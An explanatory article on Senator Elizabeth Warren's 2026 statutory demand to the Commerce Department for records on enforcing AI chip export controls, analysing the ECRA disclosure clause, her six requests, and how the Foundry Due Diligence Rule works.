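# Elizabeth Warren's 2026 statutory demand for records on AI chip export enforcement

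## The July 2026 letter and the background to it

On July 17, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, to demand records on how the Commerce Department was enforcing US export controls on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips. She gave him until August 7 to produce them. In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted on its website, she invoked a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the law under which Commerce controls exports of commercial technology. The clause requires Commerce to hand over information obtained under its export rules when the chair or ranking minority member of a responsible committee asks for it.

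Warren was the ranking minority member of the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, meaning its most senior Democrat. This let her make a statutory request, which an agency is required by statute to meet, on her own signature, without a committee vote or the consent of the Republican chairman, Tim Scott. A senator in the minority has few other ways of getting documents from an unwilling agency. After the Democrats had won control of Congress, Curi (2026) wrote in *The Nvidia scandal is Elizabeth Warren's moment* that Warren was likely to take the chair in January 2027, which would bring her greater investigative resources, control of the committee's agenda and the ability to pursue subpoenas. The Republicans still held those advantages in July 2026.

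Warren's letter is dated July 17, but she published it on July 23, and the Senate Banking Committee's press release, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), describes her as sending it "today". Kessler had three weeks to answer from the date on the letter, or fifteen days from its publication.

Warren had already invoked the clause on December 22, 2025. She and Representative Gregory Meeks, the ranking Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used it to ask Kessler for information on the decision to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 model to China. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025) gave January 12, 2026 as the deadline. That request concerned sales the administration had openly approved, while the July letter concerns chips that might reach China without US government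 approval.

### Export licences, BIS and the Banking Committee

An export licence is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. Most American goods leave the country without one. ECRA gives the President the power to regulate exports and directs the President to use it mainly through Commerce. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Kessler heads, does this work. BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set out which goods need a licence, and for which destinations and buyers. It also decides on licence applications and investigates violations.

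An exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, which sorts controlled goods into numbered classes, to see whether the item's class needs a licence for the destination country. The buyer or the intended use can also trigger a licence requirement. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the controls cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which an item changes hands inside a foreign country. Many advanced chips never enter the United States, but the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also cover goods that foreign factories make with US technology or tools, so a US agency can regulate a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia.

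In a follow-up letter of July 29 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Warren wrote that BIS processed 30,500 licence applications in 2025, about 20% below the yearly average for 2019 to 2023. The average application took 62 days, against 38 in 2023. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods, and Warren complained that it had added no companies since October 9, 2025. (Later in the letter she asks why there were only four additions in 2026, apparently confusing additions with the four regulatory notices that BIS issued that year.) At a House hearing on July 14, according to Legis1, Kessler called his enforcement unit overburdened and defended a request for a budget increase of $215 million.

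Chip export policy falls to the Senate Banking Committee because export controls are on the list of subjects the Senate assigns it, which Vote Smart's *Legislative Committees* reproduces. The committee used this authority in July 2022, when it called Alan Estevez, Kessler's predecessor, to a hearing on BIS (*Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Export Controls*, 2022). The corresponding House committee is Foreign Affairs, where Meeks sat and where Kessler testified three days before the date on Warren's letter.

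### Why the United States restricts AI chips to China

Developing and running the most capable AI models takes very large numbers of specialised chips. The United States restricts exports of these chips to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for such models, because the models have military as well as civilian uses. Since October 2022 BIS has widened its controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them, "albeit in fits and starts", as the law firm Morrison Foerster puts it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In ECRA, Congress made it US policy to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential. In their December 2025 request, Warren and Meeks pointed out that the Justice Department had called H200 chips "integral to modern military applications".

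The controls allow BIS to license exports, and under President Donald Trump it began to grant some significant licences. In December 2025 Trump gave Nvidia permission to sell H200 chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds. The ranking Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee (2026) and the House Ways and Means Committee later described how the arrangement works, and they consider it an unconstitutional export tax. As they describe it, the chips, which are made for Nvidia in Taiwan, first go to the United States for a security review. The government collects a 25% tariff when they enter, and Commerce then licenses their export to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule of January 15, changed the criteria for such licence applications. The first H200 chips had begun to ship by the July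 14 hearing.

When Warren wrote, the administration was allowing some powerful chips to go to China, so the export controls were not a total ban with a single loophole. This does not fully answer her complaint, because licensing at least lets the government learn who the buyer is and attach conditions or refuse.

### Foundries and the AI Diffusion Rule

A foundry manufactures chips designed by other companies. The most important one here is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's chips. Controls on the sale of finished chips do not fully cover foundries, because a customer can order large numbers of chips made to its own design. If that customer is a front, the foundry may be making chips for a company it could not lawfully supply. The Chinese technology company Huawei used a shell company to order advanced chips from TSMC, "potentially millions" of them according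 to Warren's letter.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published two rules within a day of each other. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world, whereas earlier rules had concentrated on China and other countries of concern. It also added exceptions to ease exports to destinations that raised no security or foreign-policy concerns. BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in response to the Huawei affair. It requires foundries to presume that certain advanced chips belong to the most tightly controlled class unless the designer or the chip passes set checks.

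Companies were to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from May 15, 2025. On May 13, Commerce announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and promised a replacement. It did not then take the legal steps needed to repeal the rule. Warren asked GAO to examine the announcement, and in May 2026 GAO found that the rule remained legally in effect while Commerce was acting as if it had been repealed. Warren therefore puts "rescission" in quotation marks throughout her letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026, in an interim final rule, a type of regulation that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was mainly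 about a different problem, the use of chips in foreign data centres by customers who connect from elsewhere.

### Warren's complaint

Warren argues that the two January 2025 rules worked only together, because the Foundry Due Diligence Rule contains no licence requirement of its own and relied on the worldwide one in the AI Diffusion Rule. By her account, when Commerce stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it left foundries free to make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries in places such as Singapore or Malaysia, from which the chips could go on to China. She calls this result inadvertent but says BIS had "every opportunity" to fix it. She asked for six categories of records that would show what the agency had told companies and what it knew.

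Two senators, one from each party, had already urged the administration on June 8, 2026 to stop contract chipmakers such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to the Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). BIS had addressed a related problem on May 31, when it issued guidance stating that selling advanced chips, such as Nvidia's, to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries requires a licence. It added a question-and-answer sheet on June 17. Warren objected that neither document dealt with contract chipmakers.

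On July 14, Kessler testified to the House committee that a manufacturer supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls. In the opening paragraph of her letter, Warren found this answer insufficient because he had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement. A ban on knowingly supplying a front company helps little if the foundry does not recognise the front, whereas a licence requirement lets the government review the sale before it goes ahead.

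In her July 29 letter, Warren extended her criticism to staffing, delays and the Entity List, and asked for answers by August 12. She did not cite the records clause, so it is an ordinary oversight letter with much less legal force than her July 17 demand.

### The demand and the Huang affair

The July demand came more than three months before the reports about Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, so they cannot have prompted it. On October 29, 2026, the *New York Times* reported that US officials saw Huang as the target of a Chinese intelligence operation. In early November, Huang admitted that he had been personally close to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore computing firm that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips since June 2024. The July letter does not mention Huang or Megaspeed, and Nvidia's name appears only in the footnotes, in the titles and web addresses of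 newspaper articles.

On November 11 Warren and Senator Chris Coons sent a separate letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) also posted. They asked Commerce, the State Department and the White House to preserve records on Nvidia's exports and on the suspected operation, and to brief members of Congress. A preservation request keeps officials from destroying records but does not oblige anyone to hand them over. Warren does not appear to have made a second request under the ECRA clause in November 2026.

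### Chronology

- January 15, 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 16, 2025: BIS published the Foundry Due Diligence Rule.
- May 13, 2025: Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- November 19, 2025: Warren asked GAO for a decision on that announcement.
- December 2025: Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China.
- December 22, 2025: Warren and Meeks invoked the ECRA clause over the H200 decision.
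- January 15, 2026: BIS published its revised licence review policy for advanced chips.
- May 12, 2026: GAO decided that Commerce should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress.
- May 31, 2026: BIS issued guidance on chip sales to Chinese companies' units abroad.
- June 8, 2026: Two senators urged tighter rules for contract chipmakers.
- June 17, 2026: BIS issued questions and answers on its May guidance.
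- July 14, 2026: Kessler testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee.
- July 17, 2026: Warren dated her statutory request to Kessler.
- July 23, 2026: Warren published the request.
- July 29, 2026: Warren sent her wider letter on BIS's performance.
- August 7, 2026: The deadline in the statutory request fell.
- October 29, 2026: The *New York Times* published its first report on Huang and the suspected spy operation.
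- November 11, 2026: Warren and Coons asked three offices to preserve records.
- November 12, 2026: The ranking Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees made their own preservation request to Commerce.
- November 19, 2026: The new BIS rule took effect, rescinding most of the AI Diffusion Rule and tightening the foundry checks.
- December 3, 2026: Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee and, under questioning by Warren, denied having lied about the diversion of chips to China.

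## What the statute requires Commerce to hand over

Warren's demand relies on a single sentence in section 1761(h) of ECRA. Most of that subsection is about keeping export information secret, but this sentence is part of an exception for Congress. The current text is in the U.S. Code under *§ 4820. Enforcement*.

### The secrecy rule and the exception for Congress

A company that applies for an export licence has to tell the government who its customer is, what it is selling and at what price. ECRA requires Commerce to withhold this information from the public, along with anything else "submitted or obtained" in connection with a licence application, a required report, an enforcement activity or other operations under the act, unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that releasing it is in the national interest. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request an agency's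 records, does not cover this material. The statute's examples are licence applications and licences, requests for advisory opinions (BIS's written answers to companies' questions about the rules) and the responses to them, licence determinations, evidence from investigations, and information connected with international agreements.

Commerce cannot use this secrecy rule against Congress, because the next paragraph of the subsection provides that nothing in the section authorises withholding information from Congress or GAO. The sentence Warren invoked goes further, providing that "any information obtained at any time" under the EAR, ECRA, or ECRA's predecessor, the Export Administration Act of 1979, "shall be made available to a committee or subcommittee of Congress of appropriate jurisdiction" when its chairman or ranking minority member asks. This expressly includes "any report or license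 application" that those laws and rules require.

Warren quoted the clause accurately but left out who receives the information and what they may do with it. The information goes to the committee, so Tim Scott and the other Republicans could read it too. Neither the committee nor any member may disclose what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that keeping it secret is contrary to the national interest. Warren could therefore read a foundry's confidential report but could not publish it without a decision by the committee, where Republicans held the majority in July 2026. The restriction would not obviously cover a letter that BIS itself wrote, because no company submitted it.

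The clause sets no deadline and no penalty for refusal. Warren chose the August 7 deadline herself. She also described Commerce as having to "provide" information, but the statute's wording is "made available", so Commerce could plausibly argue that letting committee staff read the files at the department is enough.

### Who may ask, and about what period

Commerce would have little to gain by disputing the committee's jurisdiction. The clause does not name the committees it covers, but the next section of the U.S. Code requires the President to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before any amendment to the EAR.

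The words "at any time" prevent Commerce from refusing because a file is old or because it collected the information under the 1979 act. Warren hardly needed those words, because five of her six requests start from the non-enforcement announcement of May 13, 2025, and the other concerns the effects of that decision and a document from June 2026.

The reference to the ranking minority member matters much more, because without it Commerce could have treated Warren's letter as a courtesy request. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, said in *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight* (2017) that, as a general rule, only a chamber of Congress, or a committee or chairman to whom the chamber has delegated the power, can conduct oversight. In its view, a ranking minority member can ask for information, but agencies have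 no obligation to accommodate the request. The office added that agencies had generally given such members only what was already public or what anyone could get under FOIA. For export licensing that would be very little, since ECRA exempts most of the records from FOIA.

Two years later the office applied the same view to a statute that mentions only committees. During Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court in 2018, the ranking Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked the National Archives for records of his time as White House staff secretary, which the Republican chairman had declined to request. The law on presidential records opens them to "any committee or subcommittee" that needs them for its business. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Requests by Individual Members of Congress for Executive Branch Information* (2019) explains its advice to the Archives that only the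 chairman could speak for the committee, unless the committee had delegated that authority to someone else. Commerce cannot read ECRA this way, because the text names the ranking minority member alongside the chairman. Neither opinion discusses the ECRA clause.

Republicans also objected to the 2017 opinion, including Senator Charles Grassley, and in July 2017 the White House promised its "best efforts" to answer members of either party. In 2019 the Office of Legal Counsel restated its legal position and quoted that promise as consistent with it, so getting an answer to an ordinary letter from a minority senator still depends on the administration's goodwill. A June commentary from the American Constitution Society (2026) says Grassley forced the White House to abandon the opinion, which overstates what he achieved, at least legally.

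Commerce might still argue that Congress cannot use a statute to give one senator a power that the Constitution gives to each chamber. This argument seems weak, because both chambers passed ECRA and a statute is at least as formal a delegation as a committee rule. The request may also need a legitimate legislative purpose. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Ways and Means Committee's Request for the Former President's Tax Returns* recounts that, in a 2019 opinion on President Donald Trump's tax returns, the office reasoned that even a committee with a statutory right to information must have such a purpose. Warren wrote that she wanted the records to inform the committee's oversight of how BIS was implementing ECRA, which is a very conventional purpose for a committee.

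### From the 1975 boycott dispute to ECRA

The clause is older than the Export Administration Act of 1979. It grew out of a dispute that began in July 1975, when a House subcommittee under John Moss, a California Democrat, subpoenaed reports that American exporters had filed with Commerce about requests to join the Arab boycott of Israel. Rogers Morton, the Commerce Secretary, refused to produce them. He argued that the confidentiality rule in the export law, which dated from 1949, applied to Congress as well as to the public. He told Moss that he was not claiming executive privilege, the President's power to keep certain information from Congress. The Attorney General agreed with Morton, but three law professors the subcommittee consulted did not.

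The subcommittee found Morton in contempt. The vote was 10 to 5, with the Republicans against, according to *Contempt citation against Rogers C. B. Morton* by Leppert (1975), a White House aide. Morton offered to let a court decide the question, or to hand over the reports if the subcommittee promised in writing to keep them confidential. Moss rejected both offers. In December Morton agreed to submit the reports under Congress's own confidentiality rules, and the full committee accepted this by 12 votes to none, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Morton Bows to Congress Demands*.

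Congress then changed the law so that no later Secretary could repeat Morton's argument. The *Export Administration Amendments of 1977* provided that nothing in the export law authorised withholding information from Congress, and that committees of appropriate jurisdiction could have "any information obtained" under it on request. The same amendment contained the first version of the limit on disclosure. In 1979, *Public Law 96-72* replaced the old export law with the Export Administration Act, which kept these provisions and added the words "at any time".

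Under the 1979 text, Warren could not have made the request herself, because it had to come from a committee. The *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1981* added the words she relied on, which let the committee's chairman or ranking minority member make the request. ProPublica's *50 USC App 2411(c)(1)*, which reproduces a later version of the act, shows that the clause stayed almost unchanged for decades. Congress carried it into ECRA in 2018 with minor changes.

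This history partly supports each side. Congress was reacting to a dispute over reports from companies, which fits a narrow reading of "information obtained". But it could have limited the clause to such reports and chose much broader words. The history helps Warren less on executive privilege. Morton had expressly not claimed it, so the 1977 amendment was a response to a different excuse.

### The six requests

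In the letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren asked BIS for the following:

1. Any "is-informed letter", advisory opinion or other written communication to a company about whether it needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips to certain buyers. These are entities with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Hong Kong, Macau or a country in the EAR's group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.
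2. The same kinds of communication to foundries and OSAT companies, which package and test chips, about whether they need a licence for the chips that the Foundry Due Diligence Rule covers.
3. All licence information for those chips, including the number of applications, their contents and supporting documents, the licences BIS issued, denied or returned without action, and the conditions it attached.
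4. Communications to any company or its representative about whether the licence requirements associated with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule remain in effect.
5. The quarterly reports that foundries file under that rule, and the "know your customer" forms used to vet chip designers.
6. Every version, including drafts, of the question-and-answer sheet of June 17, 2026, and any assessment of whether the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule affected the foundry licence requirements.

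An is-informed letter is a notice from BIS telling a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It lets BIS impose this requirement without changing the published rules for everyone. Such letters could show that BIS was controlling foundries privately while its public guidance did not mention foundries. This would weaken Warren's complaint, so her requests were not designed only to collect evidence in her favour.

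Warren asked for drafts of the June sheet because of its file name. She said BIS first posted it under a name beginning with "fdd-faqs", apparently for "Foundry Due Diligence", and later changed the name to "May-31-FAQ" without explanation. Earlier versions might show that BIS had written guidance for foundries and then removed it, or that someone had chosen the wrong file name. Warren also cited a June 23 Politico Pro article headlined "Commerce nixed tighter China guidance for chipmakers".

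### Company filings and licence records

Warren has the clearest right to the quarterly reports and the customer-screening forms. The EAR require foundries to file the quarterly reports, and the clause covers any report that the EAR require. Her right to the forms is equally clear once BIS has received them. Commerce could not refuse on the ground that they contain trade secrets, because the confidentiality rule does not authorise it to withhold information from Congress.

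But the duty covers only what the government has obtained. If a foundry has kept a screening form in its own files, Commerce does not yet have it to hand over. ECRA lets the Secretary require companies to produce their records, but the clause does not oblige the Secretary to do so whenever a senator asks. A thin set of reports would still be useful to the committee, because it would raise the question of whether foundries were filing what the rule required.

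The text also names licence applications, and their supporting documents would be hard to separate from them. Including licences, denials and conditions takes slightly more argument, because BIS writes these itself. Commerce could say that it issues licences and does not "obtain" them, but the confidentiality rule lists licences and licence determinations among the information "submitted or obtained", and a licence largely repeats what the applicant told the government.

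A court has accepted a similar argument from Commerce. In 1985 a requester sought the names of companies with licences to export to the Soviet Union under FOIA. The 1979 act exempted information "obtained for the purpose of consideration of, or concerning, license applications", and the requester argued that this did not cover licences already granted. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Lessner v. United States Department of Commerce* (1987), noting that members of Congress had used "licenses" and "license applications" interchangeably. The case does not settle what Congress can see, because it was about public access and the names had come from the applicants. Still, it would be awkward for Commerce to read "obtained" broadly when withholding records from the public and narrowly when withholding them from a congressional committee.

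Others have read the clause as covering licensing records generally. A newer statute makes Commerce report every year on licence applications involving certain listed companies. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, ECRA already required Commerce to provide this kind of information, and any other information related to export licences, when a chair or ranking member requested it. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, took a similar position in the committee's *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023), calling production under the clause a "legal obligation".

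Warren asked for licences to export the relevant chips "under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule", but she also argues that this rule contains no licence requirement. Commerce could therefore take the request literally and reply that no such licences exist. The more natural reading is that she cited the rule only to identify the chips, and that any licence to export them counts. She also asked for the number of applications. The clause does not clearly require BIS to produce a new tally, but the committee could count the applications itself.

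### BIS's letters to companies

Commerce's best argument, and a respectable one, is that BIS did not "obtain" the material sought in three of the six requests, because BIS wrote it and sent it out. In ordinary English, an agency obtains what others give it, not its own letters. ECRA uses "obtain" this way elsewhere, for instance where it empowers the Secretary to "require, inspect, and obtain books, records" and other information from any person. The two examples in the clause, reports and licence applications, are also things that companies file.

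Warren's best answer comes from the structure of the confidentiality rule. The rule lets Commerce withhold "information obtained under this subchapter" only as far as a statute permits, and makes an exception for a class of information that Commerce must keep from the public. An exception normally covers part of what the general rule covers, so everything in that class should count as information "obtained". The class expressly includes BIS's responses to requests for advisory opinions. If those responses are "obtained" information in the first paragraph of the subsection, it is hard to see why the same word should exclude them in the second.

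The first paragraph refers to information "submitted or obtained", while the duty to Congress mentions only information "obtained". Commerce could argue that Congress therefore meant the duty to be narrower, but the difference in wording is weak evidence of that, because the duty explicitly includes licence applications, which companies submit.

The narrow reading could also make it harder for Commerce to withhold records under FOIA. If its advisory opinions and is-informed letters are not information "obtained" under ECRA, a FOIA requester could argue that the special secrecy rule does not protect them. BIS would then have to rely on FOIA's other exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and defend its redactions case by case.

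On balance, Warren has the better claim to the advisory opinions. The is-informed letters are a closer call. BIS sends them on its own initiative rather than in response to a request, but a letter telling a company that it needs a licence could reasonably count as a licence determination or "information pertaining thereto". Her claim to "other written communication" is the weakest, because the phrase could include any email from a BIS official to a chip company. However, an email that answers a company's question about the rules serves much the same purpose as an advisory opinion, and Commerce would struggle to justify treating the two differently.

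Warren asked for communications "provided to" companies but not for the companies' own letters to BIS, which BIS plainly did obtain. Commerce would have found it much harder to refuse a request for every question that foundries had sent BIS about the licence requirement. Those questions would also have shown whether the companies were confused about the rules, although not what BIS told them.

Commerce would have a weak claim that these letters are privileged as internal deliberations, since BIS had already sent them to people outside the government. It could still argue that particular letters would expose an investigation or intelligence about a Chinese buyer. That might justify redactions or a closed reading room, but probably not withholding all of the letters.

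### Drafts and internal assessments

Warren's sixth request has the weakest support in the statute's text. A draft that never left BIS is not something BIS obtained, unless "obtained" means "held", and Congress could have written "held" or "in the possession of". Reading "obtained" that broadly would turn a clause about export information into a right to see almost every document in the agency.

Warren's best argument is that the subsection forbids using the secrecy rule to withhold any "information" from Congress, not just information "obtained". But that prohibition removes only one ground for withholding and does not require Commerce to produce anything. She could argue more narrowly that an internal assessment probably contains facts from foundries, chip designers or licence applications, and that those facts are information "obtained" wherever BIS has recorded them. On this reading,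 Commerce would have to give the committee the facts but could remove its officials' analysis, which Warren wanted most.

Even if the clause did cover these documents, Commerce could claim executive privilege. One form, the deliberative process privilege, protects advice and opinions that officials exchange before the government makes a decision. The usual justification is that officials will be less candid if they expect outsiders to read their drafts. Trump reserved the power to claim privilege on the day he signed ECRA into law as part of a defence bill. In his *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* (2018), he listed section 1761 among provisions that "purport to mandate or regulate" the release of privileged information to Congress or the public. He wrote that his administration would apply them consistently with his constitutional authority to withhold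 information that could impair national security, foreign relations, law enforcement or the performance of his duties.

A signing statement does not amend a statute, and this one only names section 1761 in a list of eighteen provisions, without discussing it. It would still matter inside Commerce in 2026, because the President who made the reservation was back in office. Because the statutory clause does not mention privilege, Warren would struggle to show that Congress meant to override a power that presidents say comes from the Constitution.

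The privilege would protect the drafts of the June sheet better than the assessments, because drafts are preliminary and the final version is already public. Whether it protects an assessment of the May 2025 decision would depend on when the assessment was written and how BIS used it. If an official wrote it beforehand, to advise on whether to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the privilege would clearly cover it. If BIS worked out only afterwards what the decision meant for foundries, the document came too late to be advice on that decision, though Commerce might say that it informed the 2026 guidance. If BIS then adopted the conclusion and applied it to companies, the document would look more like a statement of policy than a deliberation, and the privilege would be much harder to defend. Warren would still have to show that BIS "obtained" the assessment.

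## How the Foundry Due Diligence Rule works

A foundry may not know what a chip it makes can do or who will use it. The customer sends the circuit layout in a design file and tells the foundry how powerful the finished product will be. US export controls on AI chips depend largely on that power, so a customer who wants to get around them has a reason to understate it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained in the preamble to the Foundry Due Diligence Rule why a foundry might not notice a false claim about a chip's performance. Performance is hard to work out from a design file, and the customer's contract may forbid the foundry from analysing the file at all. The foundry may also have no control over packaging. A finished processor can contain several dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, so a customer could order fairly ordinary dies and pay an OSAT company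 to combine them into a much more powerful product. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a compliance guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also says that foundries have had serious trouble detecting false performance claims.

To help foundries, BIS published a "red flag" in October 2023, a warning sign that obliges a company to investigate before it ships. It covered products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast type of stacked memory that AI processors rely on. By January 2025, BIS had concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also reach the controlled performance levels. A customer could therefore order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors without triggering the warning.

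### Huawei's chips from TSMC

US sanctions have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since September 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's most advanced AI processor, and found a TSMC die inside. TechNode's *Huawei AI chip possibly made by TSMC triggering US export control investigation* (2024) reported that TSMC had itself contacted the Commerce Department and that the company said it was not aware of being under investigation.

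The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, according to two people quoted in a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal (2025). Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei and, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, said it had submitted a detailed investigation report. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November 2024 Commerce ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips suitable for AI made with 7-nanometre or more advanced processes, and in January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the Entity List.

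Sophgo was based in China, and the controls already required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips there. The case therefore differs from the diversion through third countries that Warren warns about, though her reference to a shell company makes the two sound alike. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND think tank, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made a chip with this design for any company headquartered in China. If he is right, TSMC failed to apply an existing restriction. The case is strong evidence that foundries can misjudge an order, but weaker evidence about buyers in third countries.

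The number of chips is uncertain. Heim estimated that TSMC made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably went to Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes a separate CSIS report, in which unnamed government officials put the figure at more than two million dies. Neither is an official finding. The preamble to the Foundry Due Diligence Rule gives no figure and does not name Huawei or Sophgo. However, Alper, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, described the rule as a response to the Sophgo revelations. "Millions" is a plausible estimate, and Warren was right to qualify it with "potentially".

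Later reports also suggest the quantity was large. TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, argues in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei depended on its stock of TSMC dies to sustain production through 2024 and 2025.

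Reuters' sources said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a penalty of that size would imply at least $500 million in illegal sales. The penalty would also far exceed the $300 million that the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for supplying Huawei. As of April 2025, Commerce had taken no public action against TSMC, which said it was cooperating.

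### Which chips the rule covers

BIS based the rule on facts that a foundry knows first-hand because it runs the manufacturing process. The rule covers logic chips, which process data rather than store it, if the foundry makes them with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process. The nanometre figure names a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers generally mean that more transistors fit into the same area. The rule also covers any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat.

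When a foundry or OSAT company wants to export or reexport one of these chips, or transfer it within a country, it must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a, the EAR class for the most powerful AI chips, and is meant for data centres. The company must meet every licence requirement for that class unless it can overcome the presumption, which it cannot do on the customer's word alone.

The presumption applies only to foundries and OSAT companies. Anyone else who exports the chip classifies it by its actual total processing performance. For a typical AI chip, this is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 4,800, which is enough to put a data-centre chip in 3A090.a. A score of 1,600 is also enough if the chip's density (its score divided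 by the area of its advanced logic dies in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. A chip that scores exactly 1,600 meets this threshold if that area is about 270 square millimetres or less.

The presumption covers a very large number of chips that are far below these levels. BIS still expected the rule to add only about 375 licence applications a year, because it thought most orders would qualify for one of the ways to overcome the presumption.

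### Three ways to overcome the presumption

The simplest way is for the chip's designer to vouch for its performance. If BIS has approved the designer, or the designer counts as "authorized", the foundry can accept the designer's datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's performance is below the 3A090.a levels. The original list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm.

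A foundry can also rely on its own transistor count if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the arms-embargoed D:5 countries, but it must attest that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* notes that BIS created no list of approved foundries, so this option does not require prior vetting of the foundry.

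If another company does the packaging, an approved OSAT company can attest to the count instead. BIS initially approved 24 OSAT companies, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC.

The limit rises in later years for packages without HBM:

| When the export is completed | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No higher limit stated |
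| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The omission of 2028 looks like a drafting mistake, since BIS is unlikely to have wanted the limit to fall back to 30 billion for one year. The closing paragraph of the same note contains a worse mistake. Read literally, it tells foundries to presume that chips below the limits are 3A090.a, but the preamble makes clear that BIS meant chips above them.

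To estimate the number of transistors on a die, the company multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into each square millimetre. It then adds the estimates for all the advanced logic dies in the package. The total can be much higher than the true number, so in close cases the company may use design software to count the transistors from the layout file.

A transistor count is a rough substitute for a performance test, but it is much harder for a customer to fake. BIS thought it "very unlikely" that a package below the limit would be an advanced AI chip. A large chip can still be harmless, so the designer's datasheet remains useful.

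As first written, the two counting options applied wherever the designer was based, so even a Chinese designer could overcome the presumption if its package had few enough transistors and a qualifying company did the packaging. In November 2026, BIS narrowed these options for designers that are neither approved nor authorized, according to Morrison Foerster. A low transistor count never overrode the Entity List, so a foundry still could not supply Huawei on that basis.

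A foundry still needs a licence or a licence exception, which is a standing permission for certain exports, if a chip's own datasheet puts it in 3A090.a. Nvidia's most powerful products are in this class. The rule made two of these exceptions available for such chips only if they come from approved or authorized designers. One of the two covers development, production and storage by private companies outside Macau and the D:5 countries. It could allow a foundry to send an Nvidia die for packaging without applying for a licence each time.

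### Authorized designers, screening forms and quarterly reports

BIS could not vet every legitimate chip designer before the rule took effect, so it created authorized status as a temporary measure. To qualify, a designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries made up largely of US allies. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent company can be located in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer must also agree to give the foundry certain information, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

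Part of this information goes into a "know your customer" form with 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the designer lacks a website, shares an address with a military site or is ordering more chips than a company of its size would need. Other questions are about overpayment and whether senior managers also work for a company on a US government screening list. If the foundry cannot explain a "yes", that answer is a red flag, and it must investigate further before going ahead.

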